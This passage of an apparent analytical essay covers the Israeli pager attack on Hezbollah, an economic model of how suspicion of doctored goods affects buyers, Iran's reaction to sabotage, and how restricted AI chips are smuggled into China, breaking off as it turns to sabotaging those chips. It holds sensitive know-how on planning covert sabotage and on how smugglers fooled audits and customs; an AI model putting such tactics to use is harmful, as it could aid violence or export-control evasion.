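The Mossad knew that Hezbollah bought pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. It set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, obtained a licence to use the Gold Apollo name and made the pagers itself. It also hired a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already dealt with. She did not know whom she was working for, so she did not have to lie to her customers as the FBI's Austrian had.

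The new model was bulkier than a normal pager, and neither it nor its battery had any history on the market. Israeli agents therefore invented one using websites, online shops and forum posts, according to Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, which drew on archived pages. The publicity also attracted ordinary customers, whom the Mossad put off by quoting high prices. The sources disagree about what Hezbollah paid. One of the former agents said the first batch was a free upgrade, while a person familiar with Hezbollah's investigation told Reuters that the seller kept lowering the price until the buyer agreed.

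When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah checked some of them with airport security scanners, and no alarm went off. It later noticed that the batteries ran down faster than they should, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. The group seems to have treated the weak battery as a defect in a cheap product, as buyers in the Soviet bloc had probably done with some of their own bad purchases.

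By August 2024, a Hezbollah operative had become suspicious of the group's pagers. Yoav Gallant, Israel's defence minister at the time, later said in an interview that Israel killed the man. The military censor cleared the interview for publication in September 2026. *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot* (Cregor, 2026) reports that Israel arranged the strike so that Hezbollah would think he was not the target. Israel also destroyed testing equipment sent from Iran, but then learned that Hezbollah was having some pagers examined anyway. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said in 2025 that the group sent three of them to Iran.

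Israel had to use the pagers or lose them. According to Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026), Gallant said Israel had meant the radios to be the main strike, but most were in warehouses when they went off a day later. Netanyahu fired Gallant, who accuses him of cancelling an earlier plan to use the devices in October 2023, so Gallant has an interest in saying that the delay wasted them.

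The early casualty figures support him on the warehouses, though. USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* reports that the pagers injured almost 3,000 people and killed at least 12, while the radios injured at least 608 and killed at least 25. Hezbollah had about 5,000 pagers and more than three times as many radios, so each pager was far more likely to hurt someone. The radios killed a larger share of the people they hurt, which fits Gallant's statement that they contained more explosive.

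Casualty estimates have risen over time. Reuters counted 39 killed and more than 3,400 wounded in the two attacks. ProPublica cites Hezbollah's figure of 42 dead, including 12 civilians, two of them children. Later reporting cited by Cregor put the toll at 59 or more killed and about 4,500 injured. The former agents said they had tested the pagers repeatedly so that the blast would hurt only the person holding one. But a saboteur cannot control who picks up a pager or stands next to it, and the deaths of children led to protests abroad and arguments over the law on booby-traps.

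Israel has never formally accepted responsibility, according to Cregor, but its prime minister and its former defence minister have both discussed the operation in public, which leaves little room for denial.

### One explosion or slow damage

The pagers and the altered vacuum pumps required different planning. Slow sabotage, such as the FBI's alteration of goods for Intering, has to do modest damage so that each failure has an innocent explanation. A hidden bomb needs no such explanation once it goes off, but until then the device containing it has to work well enough for people to keep using it. The saboteur gains nothing if the buyer finds the bomb first.

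Waiting is much riskier for a bomb than for a part that does a little harm every month. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer has a 2 percent chance of discovering the flaw each month. The part will do harm for about 50 months on average, and the buyer cannot undo that harm. A bomb that has to wait ten years has only about a 9 percent chance (0.98^120) of going undiscovered that long.

The radios went undetected for about ten years, so the risk of discovery must have been low, perhaps partly because so many were in storage. But stored radios were also unlikely to injure anyone. The pagers were more effective because people used them every day, but daily use also gave Hezbollah a chance to notice the weak batteries.

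A hidden bomb lets the attacker choose when to strike, at least until the buyer becomes suspicious, and see afterwards whether it worked. The CIA seldom learned whether a bad missile part had reached a missile. But setting off the bomb reveals the method. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that," one of the former agents told CBS News. A defect that works slowly can keep doing damage after the first few failures, as long as the buyer blames them on something else.

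## What suspicion costs a buyer who cannot tell good goods from bad

Gus Weiss believed that even if a double agent warned Moscow about the CIA's tampering, the United States "still could not lose", because the Soviets would probably reject everything Line X had collected, including unaltered goods.

Weiss also maintained that nobody ever detected the programme, so by his own account he never learned whether he was right. But economists have studied markets where buyers cannot tell good goods from bad since 1970, and Iran later had to decide what to do about purchases it had good reason to distrust.

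### Akerlof's market for lemons

The American economist George Akerlof described the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as his example. The owner of a car knows whether it is a "lemon" (a bad car), but the buyer does not. Buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for owners of good cars, so some keep them, the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer less again. Trade can stop altogether, according to lecture notes from MIT, even though at any given price some owners would sell and some buyers would pay it.

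Akerlof wanted to measure "the economic costs of dishonesty", among other things. Those costs include the losses of cheated buyers and the honest trade that never takes place because buyers are afraid of being cheated. Weiss was counting on the second cost, with the CIA as the dishonest seller.

In some ways a smuggler's customer is worse off than someone buying a used car. Akerlof discussed remedies such as guarantees and brand names, but a guarantee is of little use to a buyer who cannot sue, and a famous brand on the box doesn't show who has opened it since. The dishonest seller may also not need a profit. If a nervous buyer demands a discount, real smugglers may drop out because they have to cover their costs, while a dealer backed by an intelligence agency can sell at a loss. Demanding a discount could then leave the buyer with a higher share of doctored goods.

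The main protection left to the buyer is a long relationship with one dealer, so intelligence agencies have worked hard to build up a seller's reputation or borrow an existing one.

### When a suspicious buyer stops buying

A small model shows how much suspicion it takes to stop the trade. Suppose a genuine unit is worth *v* to the buyer, a doctored one causes a loss *L*, and either costs *p*. The buyer believes that a share *q* of the units on offer are doctored. Buying without inspection pays if

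(1 − *q*)*v* − *qL* > *p*.

The buyer can also inspect each unit at a cost *c*, and inspection catches a share *d* of the doctored ones. The buyer still loses the price of a unit it rejects but avoids the damage, so inspection is worth paying for if *c* < *qdL*.

Suppose *v* is $60,000, *p* is $40,000, *L* is $200,000 and *d* is 0.5, all invented figures. A buyer who trusts the supply completely expects to gain $20,000 per unit. Each percentage point of suspicion reduces that gain by $2,600, so buying without inspection stops paying when *q* reaches about 7.7 percent. Even at a believed share of 1 percent, it is worth spending up to $1,000 to inspect each unit. The table shows the buyer's expected gain per unit if inspection costs $1,000.

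| Believed share of doctored units | Without inspection | With a $1,000 inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | $19,000 |
| 1% | $17,400 | $17,400 |
| 5% | $7,000 | $11,000 |
| 10% | −$6,000 | $3,000 |
| 12% | −$11,200 | −$200 |

Even an inspection that catches only half the doctored units keeps the buyer in the market until *q* is nearly 12 percent. If it caught 90 percent at the same price, the limit would be almost 24 percent. The model leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost when a frightened inspector rejects sound machines.

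Weiss expected the Soviets to reject the technology they already had as well as what they were offered next. Scrapping an installed machine takes much more suspicion than refusing a new one, because the buyer has already paid for it and gains only if the expected damage is greater than the machine's remaining value. With the same figures and no inspection, the expected damage is that high only when *q* is above 23 percent. A buyer could easily be worried enough to cancel its next order but still keep running every machine it owns.

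The result also depends heavily on how much the part is worth to the buyer. If a whole weapons programme is stalled for lack of a part, that part might be worth $500,000 to the buyer instead of $60,000. The buyer would then keep buying without inspection until it thought about two-thirds of the units were doctored. Suspicion is therefore likely to stop the purchases that matter least to the buyer.

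### How much a rumour can do

The buyer's decision depends on *q*, which is a belief, so a saboteur can change the decision without altering any goods. Suppose a buyer plans to buy 1,000 units, all of which are genuine, but a rumour convinces it that 10 percent are doctored. If it thinks the flaw is impossible to find, it cancels the order and gives up a gain of $20 million. If the saboteur had doctored 10 percent and the buyer had suspected nothing, the buyer would have been $26 million worse off than with sound goods. In this example, a false rumour does about three-quarters as much harm as a successful operation and costs the saboteur almost nothing.

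A rumour does far less harm if the buyer can inspect the goods. At $1,000 a unit, inspecting 1,000 units costs $1 million, and the buyer still gets the goods. Clean results also weaken the rumour. If 10 percent of the units were doctored and each inspection had a 50 percent chance of detecting a doctored unit, there would be only about an 8 percent chance of finding nothing in 50 inspections. A rumour will therefore last longest if it concerns a flaw that tests are unlikely to reveal, or if the buyer sometimes finds a doctored unit.

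Weiss was probably right that an exposed operation could still do harm, but it might do much less than one that stayed secret. Undetected sabotage costs the buyer $2,600 a unit for each percentage point of goods doctored, while giving up the trade costs $20,000 a unit. If less than 7.7 percent of the goods are doctored, the saboteur does more harm when the buyer finds out, panics and stops buying. Above that share, exposure saves the buyer money.

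People who discover sabotage sometimes overestimate it. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, mention a petty criminal whose attacks on British naval shipyards during the American War of Independence convinced panicked officers that they faced a much larger and better-directed gang. The article argues that lingering doubt about the cause of a failure can matter as much as the physical damage, partly because the search for a culprit sets colleagues against one another.

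### What Iran did once it was suspicious

Iran is the best available case for studying the effects of suspicion, because it knew about some of the sabotage and had to keep buying abroad. Suspicion seems to have harmed it. After the Stuxnet worm became public in 2010, the Russians finishing Iran's Bushehr reactor stopped work to check whether it had infected their systems. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, told NPR that one benefit of such operations was the "paranoia and fear" they built up about anything Iran bought.

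Suspicion also spread to companies and equipment with no known connection to sabotage. According to The Jordan Times' *Iran says sabotage prevented at nuclear facility*, some Iranian officials suggested that particular European firms might have sold Iran faulty equipment with the knowledge of American intelligence agencies and the firms' own governments. After the 2024 pager attack on Hezbollah, Iran's Revolutionary Guards suspended the use of communication devices, the London newspaper The JC reported. This is close to what Weiss predicted, since an attack on one organisation's pagers led another to stop using its own devices.

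Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London run by Ian Stewart, formerly of Britain's Ministry of Defence, studied Iran's purchases in detail. Its first study of sabotage, *Sabotage?* (2014), examined the allegedly sabotaged equipment that Iran exhibited that September. The group had to correct its work twice, because it had mistaken a picture from a similar exhibition in 2012 for a new one and had identified as "pumps" some items that were probably centrifugal separators. The mistakes suggest that the researchers were working largely from photographs, which could hardly show whether anyone had tampered with the goods.

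Project Alpha found new information in the exhibition about Iran's procurement preferences and methods, and about gaps in UN sanctions. Displaying doctored goods in public therefore has a drawback for the victim that Weiss did not mention, because it also shows export control officials what the victim has been buying.

Stewart told the New York Times, in the 2015 article that Derasat republished, that the sabotage had "clearly slowed things down". He did not say how much of the delay came from broken equipment rather than extra checking. Sanctions and inexperience also slowed the programme, so it may be impossible to separate the effects of each cause.

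But suspicion did not stop Iran from buying. Stewart's colleague Nick Gillard said in July 2015 that Iran had been "very successful" at illicit procurement, according to a news article reposted on the blog andrewtheprophet (2015). Project Alpha had recorded 330 Iranian attempts to obtain nuclear components, worth a confirmed $250 million. Gillard thought this was perhaps 20 or 30 percent of the total, which would put Iran's spending at roughly $1 billion over 30 years.

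These figures are a less direct test than they appear, because they cover three decades, including many years before Iran had much reason to suspect its suppliers. Yearly purchase counts from before and after the power supplies blew up at Natanz in 2006 would better show the effect of suspicion. Still, the Iranians who ordered the aluminium tubes were buying as late as 2012, and they complained to a business associate about the weaker grade. The complaint suggests that they blamed a dishonest dealer, since they would probably have kept quiet if they had suspected American agents. Weiss's effect depends on the buyer blaming sabotage, because a buyer that blames ordinary fraud may only change dealers.

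Iran probably kept buying because it had few alternatives. A second study, Project Alpha's *Iran's illicit procurement* (2015), by Stewart, Gillard and John Druce, found that Iran built its uranium enrichment and heavy water programmes on imported technology and expertise. In the model, this means *v* was very high.

### How buyers adapt

In 2014 Iran opened a specialised laboratory to identify and prevent sabotage. According to Gulf News' *Iran claims sabotage attempt at nuke plant*, Iranian officials also said that their scientists had caught tampered pumps before anyone installed them, and that the contractor who sold them did not know about the tampering. If that is true, Iran could have discovered the tampering only by examining the pumps, not by questioning the contractor more closely.

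A buyer's engineers also learn from each doctored item they find what to look for next time. They should then catch a larger share, at least until the saboteur changes methods, and the buyer should lose less to suspicion. A laboratory is expensive to set up, but it can check purchases for years. A buyer who catches doctored goods early may therefore be harder to fool than one who has never seen any.

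A buyer can also switch suppliers. Rovner and colleagues note that states can replace faulty parts and find other suppliers, and they doubt that sabotage alone will stop a government determined to build a nuclear weapon. Switching works well if the buyer knows which dealer was responsible for the faulty parts, but otherwise a new dealer may be no safer than the old one and has no record of good deliveries.

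A state can also build the technology at home. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a home-made substitute would bring the buyer a net gain of $10,000 a unit. The buyer would now give up uninspected foreign units once it believed about 3.8 percent of them were defective, instead of 7.7 percent, and would lose only $10,000 a unit. A buyer with a decent substitute is easier to scare away but suffers less from leaving. It may also improve its own product until export controls no longer matter much, which would be a poor result for the country that imposed them.

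Exposure also hurts the saboteur. The seller can no longer meet his customers safely, and the agency loses the information he gathered, which in Operation Intering was probably worth more than the damage done by the sabotage. Weiss could say that the United States "could not lose" only because he counted Soviet losses and left out American ones.

### Why the target should not expect sabotage

The formal model in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) leads to nearly the opposite advice from Weiss's. In the model, a government is deciding whether to continue a difficult project, such as a nuclear programme, while another state threatens sanctions. Secret sabotage makes the project look less likely to succeed. If the government blames its own engineers for the failures, it may decide that the project is not worth the sanctions.

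Their main example is Stuxnet. By some estimates, up to 10 percent of the centrifuges at Natanz would have failed in normal operation, but perhaps more than 20 percent did, and the instruments showed nothing wrong. Iran shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists. One participant in the operation said the aim was to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid".

This works only while the government thinks sabotage is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the government would abandon a project if it believed the chance of success was below 30 percent, and that sabotage makes the chance look half as high as it is. If the government thinks sabotage is 10 percent likely, it will abandon a project whose true chance of success is as high as 54 percent. If it thinks sabotage is 90 percent likely, it corrects for most of the distortion and gives up only when the true chance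 is below about 32 percent.

If the attacker then stops the sabotage while the government still expects it, the government will see accurate results, assume they are too pessimistic, and continue a project whose true chance of success is as low as 16 percent. So the attacker has to keep paying for sabotage that gains it almost nothing. Vićić and colleagues conclude that states should keep such abilities secret and be careful about persuading others that they have abilities they lack, which is a strong argument against spreading rumours.

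The model assumes sabotage does no physical damage, so it understates the harm doctored goods can do. It also concerns a different decision from the one Weiss had in mind. A government that learns of sabotage has reason to distrust its suppliers, as Weiss said, but also to trust its own engineers more. It may buy less abroad but become more determined to finish the project.

American officials seem to have wanted both effects in Iran. According to the New York Times article, the sabotage was supposed to cause failures that looked random, but officials also saw it as a signal that Washington had other ways of dealing with the programme. Those aims conflict, because Iran could not receive the signal without suspecting that some failures were deliberate.

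The signal may also have made negotiation harder. Maher (2012), in *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program*, argued that covert action, including the sabotage of Iran's suppliers, had become "self-defeating" because it deepened hostility and would make compromise less likely. Iran still agreed to limit its nuclear programme in July 2015, so the mistrust did not prevent a deal, though it may have delayed one.

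## How restricted AI chips reach China

Smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up the power of different AI chips. Epoch is 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power, and its upper figure would be more than half.

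The chips mostly travel inside complete servers, which usually hold eight GPUs each, or on the circuit boards that go into them. Private companies handle the chips at nearly every stage.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so Epoch estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving the legal trade and once from chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news reports, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, and the other involves GPUs that seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Epoch reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected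 smuggling.

Epoch's estimate depends most on its allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of the trade, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody knows the rate for chips.

The estimate depends heavily on this guess, as a rough version of the calculation shows. Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed GPUs reached China, along with everything in the smaller cases, and that 80 percent of this is accurate. Detected smuggling would then be about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If that is 25 percent of all smuggling, the total is roughly 610,000, not far from Epoch's median of 530,000 for this method. A detection rate of 80 percent would give a total of 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent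 would give 1.5 million. The span between those two results covers nearly all of Epoch's range.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market (resale outside the maker's authorised channels) by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Sales per seller are much harder to judge, and Epoch's usual range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adjusted for buyers who don't use resellers, this method gives a median of 700,000.

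Epoch averaged the two results to get 660,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on press reports and may count some of the same chips. Epoch acknowledges that averaging them narrowed the interval, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) covered 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended CNAS's work to 2025. The table gives each estimate in H100-equivalents, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

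| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These three measurements are not independent, since Epoch also borrowed CNAS's approach to the resale market. Much of the difference comes from the type of chip. Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, from Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell generation.

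An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in playing down the trade, because evidence of large-scale smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

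Nvidia may still be partly right about what smuggled chips can do. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes involving a few thousand chips were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more that frontier developers need. But he thought such schemes could supply research institutions and military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters.

### From North Carolina to Hong Kong

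One of those smaller schemes best shows how a purchase works. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, owned a Houston shell company, Hao Global. In October 2024, according to The Wire China's account of the court papers, the company bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so the price was at least $22,500 per GPU.

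Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. In November a logistics company collected the goods from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

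The payments also moved indirectly. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million that originated in China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that payments came through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

Hsu seems to have used his customers' money to buy what they ordered. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which carried 2,400 GPUs. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user.

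Commerce Department agents stopped the first 32 of these baseboards in Atlanta in February. The ring then switched to warehouses around New York, where workers opened Lenovo's boxes and covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, directed the work through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Investigators found five such shipments. The export papers listed the goods as "adapters" bound for Canada, which was probably a stop on the way to China.

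In May 2025, after a tip, an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey, and other agents quietly removed the GPUs stored there. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May, someone connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips, but wanted a team to inspect them first. A week later the inspectors opened the boxes in a government warehouse and compared the contents with photographs. They were satisfied, and the $1 million arrived soon afterwards. When the smugglers came back the next day with three trucks, agents seized the goods.

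Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Gong and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly organised the inspection, pleaded not guilty and were awaiting trial in Houston in early 2026. The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, covered exports and attempted exports of more than 7,000 GPUs worth about $160 million. Epoch counts only 1,776 of them as having reached China.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

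The allegations involving Super Micro are on a far larger scale. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the original charges, brought in March 2026, against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

According to the indictment, the defendants got a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The servers went from Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to the company, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

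Prosecutors say the defendants accounted for the servers by filling a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas before an audit by Super Micro and an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. The defendants presumably expected the inspectors to count boxes and read serial numbers without switching anything on.

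Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw, who is awaiting trial, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao. They accuse Shao of financing server purchases for Megaspeed, hiding them behind other companies and helping to arrange shipment to China. Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

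The new indictment may also affect Epoch's estimate. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's staff found only about 86,000 in its data centres. Epoch treated the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled and assumed Megaspeed was not involved in the Super Micro case. But the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a conspiracy that acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. If some of the missing GPUs were in the Super Micro servers, Epoch counted them twice.

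Huang told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to see "some of the boxes". He also defended his earlier statements, saying he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Five days later, prosecutors alleged that it had. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The Senate's inquiry is continuing, and senators have raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

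### Forged papers and small orders

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The group allegedly forged papers showing that 130 B300 servers would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four left, travelling through China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56, whose paperwork listed Japan as the destination. Prosecutors allege only the use of false documents, not hacking or counterfeit hardware (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026).

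American prosecutors have brought other cases this year. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest in October of a technology company's owner accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes three people who allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand.

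Some purchases are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in all, or about $30,000 each, and were part of much larger contracts with companies with no credentials as suppliers. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

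C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These sums are tiny compared with those in the Super Micro case. But C4ADS counted only chips that were named in the records, so its search would miss GPUs that a smuggler had labeled "adapters".

### Where an outsider could get in

An outsider could have reached the goods at several points in these cases. In the Hao Global scheme, Lenovo's boxes went through a logistics company and then to warehouses where workers opened them. CyberScoop reports that one worker told investigators the pay was in cash and instructions came by group chat. Super Micro's servers went through Taiwan and then Southeast Asia, where a contractor repacked them.

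In the clearest example, the staged handover, the government held the smugglers' GPUs for at least a week, let the buyers' team inspect them, and took a payment for their return. But the inspectors were checking that these were the missing goods and had no reason to suspect tampering. Agents seized the chips before anyone could install them, so the episode shows that the government had access to the goods, but shows little about how closely a buyer would examine them later.

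Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, and in at least one case inside the servers themselves. This too is evidence only of physical access, because hiding a tracker takes far less knowledge of a machine than altering how it works.

An agency could also pose as a seller. Erich Grunewald, who has studied chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that "quite a lot of people" smuggle opportunistically, including legitimate traders who notice how profitable GPUs are. Pallets from an unrelated vendor in Massachusetts turned up at the New Jersey warehouse alongside Hsu's. Another American dealer with a shell company would not look strange in this market. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers there can look for customers fairly openly.

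Large orders would be harder to win, because the people who place them seem to prefer traders they know. In the messages about recovering the GPUs, an employee of Yuan's parent company in Beijing called Fortune Global a "best friend". The company had used Fortune Global's apparent parent as a major supplier as recently as 2022. An agency would probably have to recruit an established broker, as the CIA recruited the Tinners, or spend years building its own business.

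Most of these points of access are in the United States or in places whose governments cooperate with it. The authorities there can simply seize what they find, as they did in Atlanta and Taiwan.

### How the trade differs from Line X

The sums are comparable to those in the Soviet case. At the prices in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips that Epoch thinks smugglers moved in 2025 would have cost around $8.5 billion from the manufacturer. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission's yearly budget for Western technology was roughly $5.5 billion in today's money. Hsu did much the same work as the diverters-for-hire who supplied Moscow, and Singapore and Malaysia now have the role that Austria and Switzerland had then.

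Line X filled orders for Soviet weapons makers from a list that one commission had approved, whereas the known buyers of smuggled chips mostly act for themselves. They include a company in Shenzhen, several universities and a maker of electrical appliances that ordered $120 million worth of chips through a broker. Many never deal with the person who gets the chips out of the United States.

Some signs point to state involvement. Scribner reports that Megaspeed allegedly supplied a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and American intelligence officials reportedly suspect a former Megaspeed executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. If those suspicions are right, this large importer may have been closer to the Soviet model than the others were. But none of these cases shows a Chinese agency collecting requests from across the country and assigning them to spies.

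A saboteur therefore has no single shopping list to steal, but has less need for one. Vetrov's documents were valuable partly because the Soviets wanted thousands of different things, whereas nearly all buyers of AI chips want the same few models, which the Financial Times has named in its reporting.

The saboteur does not know who the final user is. A server sold to a trader in Hong Kong might go to a weapons laboratory, a university or an online shop, and the trader may not know which. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that smuggled chips "disappear into unknown end-uses". The CIA had the same problem after delivery, but it could at least tell from Soviet requirements which industry had placed the order.

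The goods are different too. Line X often wanted a single example of something that Soviet engineers had never handled. Smuggled AI servers are mostly new, standard products from well-known makers, and Chinese companies already run many thousands of them. A buyer who suspects one machine can compare it with another of the same model. (China also has repair shops for restricted GPUs and a trade in fake ones, which give buyers other reasons to be wary.)

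### Ways around the smugglers

Chinese companies can get computing power without smuggled chips. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, nearly twice the central estimate for smuggling.

Legal imports have depended on changing rules in both countries. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier American limits, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports. For that $18 billion, China got only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each, more than four times the price in the Super Micro case. This unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory, which was the H20's strength, so it understates the chip's value. Even so, a company training large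 models had good reason to pay a smuggler's markup for something faster.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China. On the same day, prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about smuggled H100s and H200s. A licensed buyer can get chips from Nvidia and has little need for a dealer like Hsu. Beijing may again limit the effect on smuggling, since its regulators were reportedly discussing whether to make companies explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. The permission also did not cover Blackwell chips, so demand for smuggled B200s and B300s is likely to continue. In early 2026, a Trump administration official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips.

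Chinese developers can also rent chips that stay abroad. Epoch says that American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to limits on its use and checks against sanctions lists. Epoch's totals leave this out, so they understate how much computing power Chinese developers can use. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A doctored chip in one of those data centres would belong to the cloud company, which might be a legitimate business with customers from many countries.

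China's own chips are the alternative that Washington can do least about. Nvidia's spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and Chinese military guidelines and government tenders favour chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910. But eight Democratic senators called the H200 "vastly more capable than anything China can make". Both statements could be true, because running military simulations takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. If so, the Chinese military, which an American saboteur would most want to hurt, may need smuggled chips less than China's commercial AI developers do.

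## What doctored AI chips could and could not damage

If a saboteur made 5 percent of the AI chips smuggled into China useless, China would lose about 1.7 percent of its AI computing power. The loss would be small partly because smugglers supply only about a third of that power, and partly because companies that run large clusters already expect GPUs to fail.

Training a large model ties thousands of GPUs to one calculation for weeks or months. The GPUs exchange results after each step, which takes some seconds, and none can continue until the slowest has finished, so one faulty machine can stop or slow all the others. Developers have had to learn to cope with this even on untampered hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs that spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful work. ByteDance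 is a Chinese company, as is Alibaba, which has published similar research, so at least some of China's biggest developers know how to handle faulty machines.

### What a buyer checks on delivery

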